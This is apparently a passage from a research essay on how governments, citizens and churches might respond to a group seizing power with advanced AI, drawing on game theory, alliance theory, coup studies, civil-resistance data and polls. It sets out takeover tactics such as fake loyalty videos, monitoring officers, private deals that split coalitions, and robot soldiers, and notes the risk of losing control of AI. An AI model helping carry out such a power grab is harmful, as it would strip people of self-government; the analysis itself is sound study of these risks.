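### When a halt would serve a state's own interest

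The usual objection to a halt is that every country would gain by cheating. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a model in which two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI, with disastrous results for both. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − *W*, and a disaster −*C*, so *W* is the winner's advantage and *C* is the harm from losing control.

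If the other side pauses, a state does best to pause too when

*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *r* − 1

If the other side races, it does best to pause when

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × *r* − 1

Here *s* is the chance that a racing winner avoids disaster (0.85), and *r* is the rival's chance of winning when both sides make the same choice. *B* is the boost from racing, equal to (1 − *s*)/*σ*, where *σ* measures uncertainty about what it takes to build a superintelligence. For two equally capable states, with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, the formulas give:

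| Cost of losing control (*C*) | Best choice for each state |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Race, whatever the other does |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Pause if the other pauses, race if it races |
| Above about 8.9 | Pause, whatever the other does |

When *C* is 1.6, the gap between losing the race and losing control is 1.6 times the gap between winning the race and losing it. Anyone who thinks losing control could mean human extinction would probably set *C* higher, so a mutual pause could last if each side expected the other to keep to it. An unequal race is harder to stop. If one state would win 88% of the time, it pauses whatever its rival does once *C* passes about 1.4, but the weaker state also pauses only when *C* is above about 3.6. Between those values, the weaker state keeps racing so that it can overtake the leader, which has paused.

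Restraint would also help, because *W* would fall if the winner could credibly promise to treat the loser better. At *W* = 0.7, the thresholds for equal states drop from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9.

The model simplifies by assuming that the states choose only once, agree about the risk, and cannot cheat in secret. A state that pauses can still win, slowly and safely, so the model describes very cautious development more than a real moratorium. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as signs that people increasingly fear losing control. But most of this evidence concerns scientists and the public, and the leaders who would have to order a pause may put *C* much lower.

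Different assumptions can also reverse the result. In the simplest model in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the United States and China would get the most economic growth by cooperating, but each has an incentive to sabotage the other.

### After a seizure of power

A group that had seized power would have much more trouble than an elected government reassuring anyone. It would have just broken some of the most public promises a government can make, and would probably have sidelined the judges, legislators and journalists who might have held it to new ones. A rule in its AI's specification would offer little reassurance, because the group would decide what the AI obeyed.

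Until it was too strong to stop, the group could back up its assurances by limiting its own power. It could admit foreign inspectors to its data centres, keep many of its chips abroad or share its best models with other countries. It could also avoid threatening its rivals' ability to retaliate after a nuclear first strike. But people who had risked prison or death to gain power might well refuse to limit it. Some foreign governments might settle for less if the group seemed interested only in its own country. That country's citizens would have less bargaining power than foreign governments, especially if AI had already replaced them as soldiers and workers.

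Once the group had a decisive advantage, nobody could punish it for breaking a promise. It might still behave well. Patell and Guest suggest that a dominant country could lose something by ruling as a tyrant rather than outgrowing its rivals in peace. After some decades of good treatment, many people might come to trust the group, but they would still depend on its goodwill and that of its successors.

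## Would other countries unite against the group or submit to it?

Governments that the group failed to reassure could join forces against it, which political scientists call *balancing*, or side with it and hope for good treatment, which they call *bandwagoning*. Stephen Walt argued in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* (1985) that balancing is usually safer. A state that sides with the strongest power has to trust in "its continued benevolence", so it does better to join countries that could not easily dominate it.

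Walt argues that states balance against threats more than against power alone. In his theory, as Schweller (1994) summarizes it in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, how threatening a country is depends on its total power, how close it is, its means of attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem. In *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* (2026), Walt uses these four factors to explain why most medium powers sided with the United States in the Cold War, although it was stronger than the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union was next door to many of them, had a large army suited to taking territory, and openly wanted to spread communism, while the United States was an ocean away and did not want their land.

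Walt expects bandwagoning mainly from states that are weak or can't find allies. Members of a balancing alliance can trust each other because each needs the others. But according to Wikisum's *Walt*, a summary of his 1987 book, a strong state has to make a sacrifice to show that it won't betray a weaker partner. A group with a decisive strategic advantage would find that very hard, for the reasons given in the last section.

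Schweller thinks Walt underestimates how common bandwagoning is. In his view, states often join a rising power to get a share of what it gains, even if nobody has threatened them.

### How threatening would the group look?

A group that captured the United States or China would be very powerful even without its AI, since it would inherit a huge economy and a nuclear arsenal. Distance would protect other countries much less than it used to, because an AI system that is good at hacking can reach Brazil as easily as Canada. Every country would therefore have a reason to worry, but none would obviously be the most threatened. That could make resistance harder to organise, because in the past a conqueror's neighbours usually led it.

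Outsiders would have trouble judging the group's means of attack, because a data centre used to design medicines could also be used to design weapons. Their reaction would therefore depend heavily on how they read the group's intentions. A group that seized the presidential palace by force would alarm everyone, but one that took over gradually, through legal appointments and software contracts, might look like an ordinary government for a long time. Walt notes that clever predators hide their intentions for as long as they can. So his theory gives good reason to expect a coalition against an open and violent power grab, but much less reason to expect one against the quiet routes that Forethought describes.

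### How often have coalitions stopped a conqueror?

Because no state has conquered the whole of Europe in modern times, many theorists concluded that balancing nearly always works. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) checked this against eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years and found no general tendency towards balance. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) report in the introduction to a companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History*, that one state came to dominate "over and over again" in their cases. Assyria, Rome and the Chinese state of Qin all overcame their rivals.

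Free riding is one reason states might not unite against the group. Suppose that ten states face subjection, which would be a loss of 1 for each of them. Each state that resists loses 0.1 but lowers the chance of subjection for all ten by 5 percentage points. Resisting reduces that state's own expected loss by only 0.05, so none of them resists, although each would be 0.4 better off if they all did. A state strong enough to lower the chance by more than 10 points would resist even if nobody else did, which helps explain why great powers balance against threats more often than small ones do.

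A conqueror can make free riding worse by offering some states a private deal. Hui, in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), describes how Qin did this. Between 356 and 221 BC, Qin started 51 wars involving great powers and met an allied response only eight times. It defeated or broke up five of those alliances and lost to the other three, though not decisively. Its six main victims were also attacking each other. In 312 BC, Qin promised the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory if he abandoned his strongest ally, but gave him only 6 after he did so. In 247 BC, after an alliance defeated it, Qin bribed officials to spread a rumour that the allied commander wanted his king's throne. The king dismissed the commander and the alliance fell apart. A group with superior AI could presumably run hundreds of such schemes at once, each tailored to the official it targeted.

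Qi Haixia argues in *Balancing in Ancient China* that Qin's rivals did try to balance against it. In her account, Qin succeeded because it avoided facing a coalition strong enough to ruin it, partly by befriending distant states while attacking nearby ones. Hui and Qi agree that Qin looked less dangerous than it was. According to Hui, it became the unmistakable threat only after 284 BC, when the other states were already badly weakened. They still had about sixty years to unite but failed to do so.

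Conquerors have also had to supply soldiers and officials for every new province. Kaufman and colleagues note that empires grow larger when their rulers find better ways to govern. AI that could replace soldiers and officials would probably be the largest such improvement ever.

Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, found that over the last five centuries states often formed coalitions against the leading land power in Europe, but much less often against the leading sea power. As power at sea became more concentrated, coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller, and more states allied with it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers.

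A country with a lead in AI might look like a sea power at first, because it would sell other countries cheap and useful services and they would have little reason to unite against it. If it later started telling them who should govern, it would look much more like a land power, but by then their banks and ministries might run on its systems.

None of this history includes nuclear weapons. Several states today could destroy an attacker's cities even after losing a war, which Qin's victims could not do. Those states need allies less, at least until somebody finds a way to disable their weapons.

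### The coalitions against Napoleon and Hitler

The coalitions that beat Napoleon and Hitler are the best-known successes of balancing, and both formed very late. France's enemies formed seven coalitions between 1792 and 1815. Prussia made peace in 1795 and stayed neutral for more than a decade. It stood aside in 1805 while Napoleon defeated Austria and Russia at Austerlitz, then accepted Hanover from him. When Prussia fought him in 1806, Austria had left the war and the Russian army was still far away. Prussia lost most of its army within weeks. In 1812 Prussian and Austrian troops marched with Napoleon into Russia. They changed sides in 1813, after the invasion had ruined his army, and Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia all fought France at the same time for the first time.

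Britain and France let Hitler send troops into the Rhineland in 1936 and annex Austria in 1938. At Munich that September they agreed to let him take part of Czechoslovakia, and Poland and Hungary took other parts. Stalin made a pact with Hitler in August 1939 and occupied eastern Poland. Italy declared war on France in June 1940, when France had nearly lost. The Soviet Union and the United States did most to defeat Germany, along with Britain, but they entered the war only in 1941, after Germany attacked the Soviet Union and Japan attacked the United States.

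Schweller reports a dispute about why this took so long. One of Walt's critics blames democratic politics, and thinks Hitler had given ample warning. Walt replies that Hitler's intentions were ambiguous before Munich, and that the democracies reacted vigorously after he seized the rest of the Czech lands in March 1939. Schweller finds Walt's answer convincing. If Walt is right, states can respond well to a threat once they recognise it, but they may not recognise it until the aggressor has already gained a great deal. That is a reason to worry that the world might not unite against a technological power grab in time.

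Both conquerors also gave their enemies time and somewhere to retreat. Neither could cross the English Channel, both sent their armies deep into Russia, and Hitler could not reach American factories. As Kaufman and colleagues note, historians have long argued that powers on the edge of Europe or beyond it, above all Russia and the United States, repeatedly saved the balance of power in Europe. If a group tried to take control of the whole world, there would be no outside power to intervene.

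### If the takeover is faster than diplomacy

The coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 took more than five months to attack, even though it had almost every advantage. Iraq's aggression was unmistakable, and Walt notes that the coalition was far stronger than its opponent. The United Nations imposed sanctions within four days of the invasion in August 1990, but the coalition did not attack until the following January.

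A group with rapidly improving AI might become much stronger in five months. On the accelerating growth curve in the first section, a leader with a one-year head start has twice a follower's capability when a year remains, and 13 times as much when a month remains. If capabilities simply added up, matching the leader would take two followers at the earlier date and thirteen at the later one. Real AI projects would not add up so neatly, but a coalition that takes a year to form may need to be several times larger than one that forms immediately.

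Governments could unite against the group faster by using alliances they already have. But if the group had captured the United States, American allies in Europe and Asia would have lost their protector and would face the threat with forces designed to fight alongside American ones.

Sabotage and missile strikes don't require a coalition. If the takeover were too fast for diplomacy, resistance from abroad would probably depend on the few states that could act alone, chiefly the United States or China, whichever the group did not control, and perhaps Russia. Their leaders would have to choose quickly between launching a dangerous attack and submitting, without knowing whether anyone would support them. A slower takeover would allow time for sanctions and joint threats, which might make war less likely, but also for the group to make private deals.

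### What could smaller states do?

Most countries have no nuclear weapons and no leading AI company, so many would probably seek protection from whoever seemed likely to win. They might do so before anyone had a decisive advantage, because their support would be worth more while the outcome was still uncertain. If enough countries did this, they could help bring about the victory they expected.

Weak governments might find siding with the group especially attractive. Schweller cites Deborah Larson's argument that a shaky regime can use a great power's support to weaken its rivals at home. A group with advanced AI could offer a dictator surveillance that he couldn't build himself. He would decide which side to take, even if his people preferred to resist.

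Some smaller states have more to bargain with. The Dutch firm ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwanese factories make most of those chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI needs. Their governments could demand guarantees in return for continued supplies. They would be wise to ask for things they could keep, such as copies of the best models and large numbers of chips on their own soil.

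This leverage would shrink over time. A group that already had enough chips to finish its project could ignore an embargo, and its AI might eventually design replacements for whatever it could not buy. The suppliers also depend partly on the United States. ASML's machines contain important American parts, and the Netherlands has restricted the company's sales to China under American pressure. The Dutch government would find it much harder to cut off the United States.

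The suppliers would be stronger together, since replacing Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and Korean memory all at once would take years. Speaking about great-power rivalry in general, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said at Davos in January 2026 that countries caught between great powers could compete for favour or "combine to create a third path". A similar bloc for AI would have the weakness that Qin exploited, because the group could offer one member a special deal to leave the bloc.

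Carney spoke after a year in which President Trump had threatened several American allies. Walt writes that the leaders of Britain, South Korea and NATO first tried flattery, gifts and small concessions. By January, he thought, former friends were starting to distance themselves, and Carney had just been to Beijing to announce a "new strategic partnership". A commentary in the Taipei Times (2026) suggested that countries might go on to form trade pacts, ad hoc coalitions or even new military alliances.

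T. V. Paul's *Restraining Great Powers* (2018) calls the milder forms of such resistance "soft balancing". Critics cited by Kaufman and colleagues say the term just describes ordinary diplomatic friction. Walt is also judging his own theory, after only a year. Still, it seems informative that allies who depended on a threatening power tried to please it first, even though its threats were public. A group that needed only a year might finish seizing power before such allies stopped trying to please it.

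### How did China react to AI in 2026?

China has the strongest reason to balance against an American lead in AI, and its officials have started to describe that lead as a threat. On 13 September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the dangers of AI. Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026) reports that Chen listed six main risks, including one to the security of China's political regime. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that he named American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, as a possible danger to China's critical infrastructure. He proposed strengthening China's own AI security.

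Chinese officials worry about losing control of AI too. China's internet regulator has warned since 2024 that future AI might seek power for itself, and President Xi Jinping said in July that AI should "always remain under human control". Even so, Beijing dismissed American calls to slow development. It may suspect that a slowdown would preserve the American lead. Political scientists call this kind of response internal balancing, in which a state builds up its own strength instead of looking for allies.

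*AI becomes the new arms race* (2026) quotes Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a think tank, as telling a conference in Malaysia that "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance." Gao is an analyst and was not announcing policy, and the means he mentioned were fairly mild. He hoped that China's open-source models would undercut American dominance, and suggested that China's control of rare earths could limit what the American military does with AI. If Chinese leaders share his view, they have given no public sign that they would go to war over it.

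China has also tried diplomacy. In September its deputy representative at the United Nations, Sun Lei, urged governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race. AsiaOne also reported that AI would be a major topic in talks between China and the United States later that month.

These reactions are weak evidence of how far China would go in a crisis, because its leaders do not seem to believe that anybody is about to seize lasting control through AI. Britain and France only protested when Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, but declared war on him three and a half years later. The reactions are better evidence of how prepared China would be to act with others. Beijing has not accepted even a slowdown in AI development, so a coalition that included China would probably have to agree on what counts as a power grab, and on what to do about it, while the group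 was already growing stronger.

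## Would the public resist, and would it support going to war?

Ordinary people would also have to choose between resisting and submitting. Those living under the new rulers could refuse to obey or work for them. Those in threatened countries could push their leaders towards war or hold them back. The best evidence about resistance to new rulers comes from coups and mass protests, and the best evidence about support for war comes from surveys.

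### Why soldiers join the side they expect to win

About half of all coup attempts fail. To find out why, Singh studied 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 for *Seizing Power* and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He thinks a coup is a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects everyone else to do. He rejects the views that it is a kind of battle, which the stronger force wins, or a kind of election, in which soldiers back the side they prefer.

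A soldier's own opinion of a coup may matter little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose he loses 10 points if he ends up on the losing side, because he may go to prison or be shot, and another 2 if he serves a coup he dislikes. If the coup succeeds with probability *p*, he expects to lose 10 × (1 − *p*) + 2 points by obeying its leaders and 10 × *p* by refusing. He therefore obeys if he puts the coup's chance of success above 60%. A soldier who likes the coup as much as the first one dislikes it obeys if he puts the chance above 40%. Their opinions of the coup change what they do only when they both put its chance of success between 40% and 60%.

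This is why plotters try to look as if they have already won, which Singh calls "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook. High-ranking plotters succeed more often, presumably because their bluff is more believable. A president who orders the takeover himself has an even greater advantage, since soldiers are used to obeying him.

The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* argues that Singh overstates the importance of controlling information. Turkey's 2016 coup failed even though soldiers seized the national broadcaster. But President Erdoğan appeared on another channel by video call that night and urged people to go out into the streets, so the plotters never convinced the country that they had won. The coup's failure therefore seems to show the risk of relying on one television station more than a flaw in Singh's theory.

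### South Korea's night of martial law

South Korea came close to losing its democracy on 3 December 2024. President Yoon Suk Yeol, whose opponents controlled the National Assembly, declared martial law on live television at about 10:30 p.m., and a military decree banned all political activity. Under the constitution, a majority of the Assembly's 300 members can end martial law, so the outcome depended on whether 151 of them could meet and vote before soldiers stopped them.

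Police blocked the gates, and special forces landed by helicopter shortly before midnight and broke windows to get in. Parliamentary staff piled furniture against the doors and sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, streamed video of himself climbing the fence and asked the public to come, and thousands did. The leader of Yoon's own party also publicly opposed him. At about 1 a.m. all 190 members who had got in voted to end martial law. The soldiers began to leave, and Yoon agreed to end martial law about three and a half hours after the vote.

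The soldiers could have stopped the vote if they had been determined to. Officers responsible for the airspace over Seoul had delayed the helicopters by about forty minutes because nobody would tell them what the flight was for. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him by phone to break down the doors and drag the members out, which Yoon denied. The commander's men never did so. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it said the Assembly had been able to vote so quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders passively.

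Singh's theory fits this well. Yoon had far more force than the Assembly but never made it look as if he had won. The live broadcasts let every officer see that parliament, the crowd and much of the president's own party opposed him, and every officer knew the others could see it too. But the soldiers may simply have thought the order was wrong. Many Koreans remember Gwangju, where the army killed large numbers of protesters in 1980. We can't separate the two explanations from one case, and Yoon's plan was also remarkably poor.

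### How often does peaceful resistance succeed?

If a takeover isn't stopped on its first night, resistance has to last longer and involve more people. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Stephan and Chenoweth compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which aimed to bring down a government, expel an occupier or win independence. They counted a campaign as a success if it had a visible effect and its goal was achieved within two years of the campaign's end. By this standard, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns and 26% of the violent ones succeeded.

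They explain the difference mainly by people's willingness to take part and to change sides. Far more people will join a strike or a boycott than a guerrilla army. A government that shoots unarmed people may lose the support of its own officials, who can switch sides without fearing that the protesters will kill them.

Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the comparison to 2019 and found that both kinds of resistance had become much less successful:

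| Period | Nonviolent campaigns that succeeded | Violent campaigns that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–2006 | 53% | 26% |
| 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| Since 2010 | Under 34% | 8% |

Governments have learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence, but Chenoweth thinks changes in the movements themselves explain more of the decline. At its peak, the average nonviolent campaign of the 1990s involved 2.7% of the population. Since 2010 the average has been 1.3%, or nearly 700,000 people in a country the size of South Korea. Recent movements also rely too much on demonstrations and too little on strikes, which do more to disrupt a government.

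These success rates may be too high. Stephan and Chenoweth admitted that their data could leave out peaceful campaigns that governments crushed at the start. Chenoweth and Stephan (2011), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a book that grew out of this research, claimed that peaceful campaigns were more than twice as effective as violent ones. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, re-examined the book and found that it had misreported some results in ways that favoured civil resistance. Other results changed when they made modest, reasonable changes to the statistical models. The book's web page has carried an erratum and corrected tables since April 2026. Crabtree and Holbein do not conclude that nonviolence fails. Unarmed people have brought down well-armed governments many times, but it is now much less certain that they do better than armed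 rebels in general.

How protesters win over soldiers is also less clear than it seemed. In the 2008 data, mass defections by the security forces more than quadrupled the odds of success for campaigns that the government met with violence. But Stephan and Chenoweth found no significant sign that peaceful methods made such defections more likely. In *Disaggregating Defection*, Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025) attribute this to researchers lumping different kinds of disloyalty together. Peaceful campaigns make soldiers more likely to shirk, criticise the regime or withdraw their support from it, while desertion and joining the other side are more common during violent campaigns. Shirking is roughly what the South Korean soldiers did, and it was enough for the resistance there to succeed.

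### If machines did the soldiers' work

If AI replaced the people a ruler depends on, nobody would be left to shirk orders, protesters would have no soldiers to win over, and a general strike would do the ruler little harm. In Seoul in 2024, more than an hour passed between the landing of the first helicopters and the vote to lift martial law. If the president had sent armed robots that obeyed him, no one on board would have questioned the purpose of the flight, and the robots would have had plenty of time to clear the assembly chamber before the vote.

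Strikers and officials might also resist by withdrawing their support. Only about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns in the 2008 data involved mass defections by the security forces. In some of the others, civilians withdrew their support instead, as in several of the Eastern European revolutions of 1989. This kind of resistance also depends on the ruler needing people's work, but automation would probably replace some civilian workers later than soldiers, since a country with robot soldiers could still need electricians.

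Partial automation could weaken resistance well before anyone has a robot army, because it changes whether the remaining soldiers expect a coup to succeed. Suppose the soldier in the example who dislikes the coup thinks it has an even chance of succeeding, and so refuses to obey. If he then learns that the plotters have enough armed drones to win without most of the army, and raises his estimate to 70%, he obeys, even though he dislikes the coup as much as before. Plotters might get the same effect by exaggerating what their drones can do.

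AI could make it easier to convince people that a takeover had already succeeded. A group that controlled the main communication networks could fill them with convincing fake videos of generals pledging loyalty, and monitor officers for attempts to check with one another. Its opponents would also have AI, which they could use to expose fakes or organise strikes. This might help them considerably, unless the group had a large lead in AI.

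All of this assumes that the machines obey whoever gives the orders. An AI trained to refuse unlawful orders could do what the reluctant soldiers did in Seoul, and more reliably, because its refusal would not depend on which side seemed likely to win. Whether such an AI existed would depend on what developers and governments had decided before the crisis, and protesters could do little about it once the crisis began.

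Without that safeguard, resistance at home would depend more on help from abroad. Stephan and Chenoweth estimated that open support from a foreign state more than tripled the odds of success against a violent government, while international sanctions made no clear difference. This estimate comes from the same disputed data and describes support for people who could still put pressure on their own rulers. If people could no longer do that, foreign governments might have to choose between abandoning them and attacking.

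### Would people in other countries support an attack?

The closest thing to a direct test concerns nuclear weapons. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, Tomz and Weeks (2013) asked Americans and Britons to imagine a country that would have its first nuclear bomb within six months and had refused all requests to stop, and whether they would support a military strike on its nuclear sites. Some respondents read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. Tomz and Weeks also varied other details, such as whether the country was an ally, so that respondents would not guess them from the type of government.

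Roughly half of the Americans and a third of the Britons supported striking a country that was not a democracy. Support was about 11 percentage points lower among Americans and 13 points lower among Britons when the country was a democracy. To find out why, Tomz and Weeks also asked respondents what they expected to happen. Respondents saw a democracy with nuclear weapons as less of a threat and thought it more immoral to attack one. Their expectations about the toll of a strike and its chances of success explained little of the difference.

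The pattern may extend beyond democracies. *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2017) describes a large survey experiment in which the Chinese public showed the same reluctance to use force against democracies. But United Nations approval seems to matter more, and Chinese respondents no longer appear to distinguish between types of government once researchers account for it. Researchers also disagree about whether racism explains the effect among Americans.

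If these results apply to a seizure of power using AI, foreigners would be more willing to attack a country after an open coup than before it, because it would no longer look like a democracy. A group that kept elections and the parliament would retain some of democracy's protection against attack. But the country in the experiment did not yet have nuclear weapons, while a captured United States would have thousands. Respondents might answer very differently if they thought about nuclear retaliation against their own cities.

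Nobody appears to have run a large experiment on attacking a rival's AI project. The closest are two tiny pilots. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a survey of 42 members of a related chat group about cooperation between the United States and China. About half of them first had to imagine being the American president. In the scenario, China's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly, China planned to put it in charge of its armed forces within weeks, and the president's advisers unanimously recommended an immediate strike with "all available capabilities". About eight people, or 38% of those given the scenario, authorised the strike. *mikko's shortform* reports a similar pilot with 40 Americans, in which 90% of conservatives and 20% of liberals authorised it.

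These samples are far too small to show what the public thinks, and the scenario strongly steered respondents towards attacking, since it offered no milder option and no dissenting adviser. The pilots suggest that some people are willing to risk a nuclear war over an AI breakthrough, at least in a hypothetical scenario, and that a proper experiment would be easy to run.

### Fear of AI and support for military AI

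*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) found that people who fear AI want more of it in the armed forces than other people do, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a scale of 1 to 7. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

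The autonomous system was the least popular use in every country, but only in Britain did its average rating, 3.89, fall below the middle of the scale. The researchers then looked at which attitudes went with support for military AI across all six uses:

| One point higher on a seven-point scale of | Change in support for military AI |
|---|---|
| Belief that AI benefits society | +0.45 |
| Willingness to use military force | +0.17 |
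| Belief that AI is dangerous to society | +0.10 |

The last figure is small but positive. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people who think AI is dangerous may conclude that their country needs it while its rivals arm themselves. Or people who see AI as dangerous may simply see it as important. The survey can't show which explanation is right, because it measured everyone's attitudes once and did not try to change them.

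An American survey gives some support to the first explanation. In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults whether the United States should develop AI-enabled weapons, and 39% said yes. Support rose to 53% in a scenario where other countries were already developing them (Axios, *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*, 2025). News of a foreign breakthrough might therefore increase public support for racing more than for slowing down.

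Wanting better weapons is not the same as wanting a war. Americans do express some willingness to fight China over other issues. Bloomberg Government's *Americans Back US Military Fighting for Taiwan if China Invades* (2025) describes a survey in which 60% would send American forces to defend Taiwan. But everyone could see an invasion, whereas the public would have to take its leaders' word for what was happening in a foreign data centre. This may not reduce support for war much. About seven in ten Americans supported the invasion of Iraq when it began, and their leaders' claims about Iraq's weapons turned out to be wrong.

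Public opinion would also have less influence on milder responses, such as hacking a rival's AI project, which a government can do without telling its voters. If the crisis lasted only days, pollsters would hardly have time to survey them. Voters matter more in a slow crisis, where leaders have to prepare openly for war and think about the next election.

### What do people think of those who control AI?

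Americans seem to dislike the idea of anyone having sole control of very powerful AI. In mikko's two pilot studies, 79 respondents in total rated their agreement that no single country should have sole control of superintelligent AI, and the average was above 6 out of 7. Liberals and conservatives gave similar ratings. One reader replied that people would probably say this about sole control of anything.

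Larger polls find similar distrust, although advocacy groups commissioned several of them. In a 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64% of American adults said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. Only 5% wanted fast development with little regulation. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) reports that in June 2026 voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. Concern was much higher among people aged 65 and over (73%) than among those under 35 (41%), which could matter if resistance meant street protests.

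People who want the government to restrain AI companies do not necessarily trust it with AI. In Rocco's *New Poll*, 76% of American voters worried in 2026 that AI could enable unprecedented government surveillance. ITIF (2026) reports a February poll of 1,976 adults, taken during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over military uses of the company's models. In that poll, 53% said AI companies should be allowed to keep their technology out of uses like domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, while 29% said the companies must give the military full access. On using emergency laws to force companies to comply, 45% were opposed and 35% were in favor.

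A group that seized power through AI would start with a suspicious public, whether it came from a company or the government. But people can easily give a pollster a cautious answer about something that has not happened. Many of the same people also want their country to lead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* describes that view, and a group could appeal to it by presenting its takeover as the only way to stay ahead of China.

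### Protest and violence against AI companies

People have already acted on their opposition to AI, nearly always lawfully. The most effective protesters have been people who don't want a data centre near their homes. Caltech researchers report that Amazon withdrew from a project in Tucson because of local concern about water, and that similar concerns ended another project in Indiana. The most common complaint is the strain on the electricity grid. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 57% of voters would keep a data centre out of their community if it had no AI-specific rules, but only 38% would if it had safety rules.

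Smaller groups protest against the technology itself. In September 2025, activists went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind to demand an end to the race for superintelligence. Members of another group, Stop AI, have blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices as an act of nonviolent civil disobedience, and police have arrested some of them.

There have also been a few violent attacks. In April 2026 someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note that read "No data centers". A few days later a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old suspect, who had allegedly then threatened the company's headquarters. Prosecutors said he had written about AI as a threat to humanity. Nobody was hurt in either attack.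 Groups campaigning for a pause in AI development condemned the attack on Altman's home.

Individuals seem to have carried out these attacks, and there is no sign of an organised armed movement against AI. If many people came to believe that a small group was about to take permanent control of their country, more of them might turn to violence. But only 8% of violent campaigns since 2010 have succeeded, and this group would probably be better at surveillance than any government so far. Stephan and Chenoweth point out that governments can easily justify a crackdown on armed opponents. The group might even welcome a few firebombings, because they would give it a reason to guard its data centres with soldiers and keep its work secret.

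## How would religious groups respond?

About three quarters of the world's people identify with a religion, so a group that seized power would soon have to deal with religious organizations. These have meeting places in almost every town, leaders whom many people trust, and often members abroad. Religious leaders have used these advantages to resist dictators, but they have also made deals with dictators or openly supported them.

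### The churches under Hitler

In July 1933, less than six months after Hitler took office, the Vatican signed a concordat, or treaty, with his government. It promised German Catholics freedom of worship and protected their schools and religious associations. In return, priests had to stay out of party politics and new bishops had to swear loyalty to the state. The Vatican wanted legal protection from a regime it distrusted, and Hitler gained international respectability. The Catholic Centre Party had already voted in March to let him make laws without parliament, and it dissolved itself two weeks before the signing.

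Many Protestants went further. That same July, the German Christians, a movement that wanted to merge Protestantism with Nazism, won about two thirds of the vote in church elections. The movement's opponents formed the Confessing Church, which declared in 1934 that the state must not become the "single and totalitarian order of human life".

The Nazis soon broke the concordat. In 1937 Pope Pius XI answered with an encyclical (a letter from the pope to the Church) called *Mit brennender Sorge*, "With burning concern". Couriers smuggled it into Germany, Catholic printers copied it in secret, and priests read it aloud on Palm Sunday. It accused the government of breaking the treaty and condemned people who made an idol of race or the state, though it did not name Hitler. The Gestapo seized copies and closed the printing firms, and prosecutors tried more priests and monks on morals charges. By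 1939 the regime had abolished most Catholic schools and youth groups.

Singh's theory of coups implies that a letter read aloud in every parish on the same morning should be powerful, because each listener knows that millions of others have heard it too. But the encyclical did not ask Catholics to do anything in particular against the government, so they had nothing to coordinate.

A narrower protest achieved more. In August 1941 the bishop of Münster, Clemens August von Galen, denounced the secret murder of disabled people in a sermon. Three weeks later Hitler stopped the central gassing programme, which had killed about 70,000 people, although doctors went on killing patients by other means. Some Nazi leaders wanted to hang Galen, but they feared losing Catholic support during the war. The regime did behead three priests who had circulated his sermons. The German bishops never protested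 as openly against the murder of the Jews.

### Why the Polish Church did better

The Polish Church also began with a deal. In 1950 its bishops agreed to urge respect for the communist state, and the state agreed to tolerate religious teaching. Three years later the government claimed control over Church appointments. The bishops refused to accept this, and the government detained their leader, Cardinal Stefan Wyszyński, until 1956.

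In 1978 the archbishop of Kraków became Pope John Paul II. When he visited Poland the next year, millions of Poles turned out to see him and saw how many they were. The independent trade union Solidarity, founded in 1980, soon had about ten million members. After the government declared martial law in December 1981, many parishes sheltered the union's supporters and gave them food and places to meet. The Church also restrained them, and its new leader in Poland, Cardinal Józef Glemp, begged Poles not to start a fight. In 1989 Church representatives helped arrange the talks that led to partly free elections.

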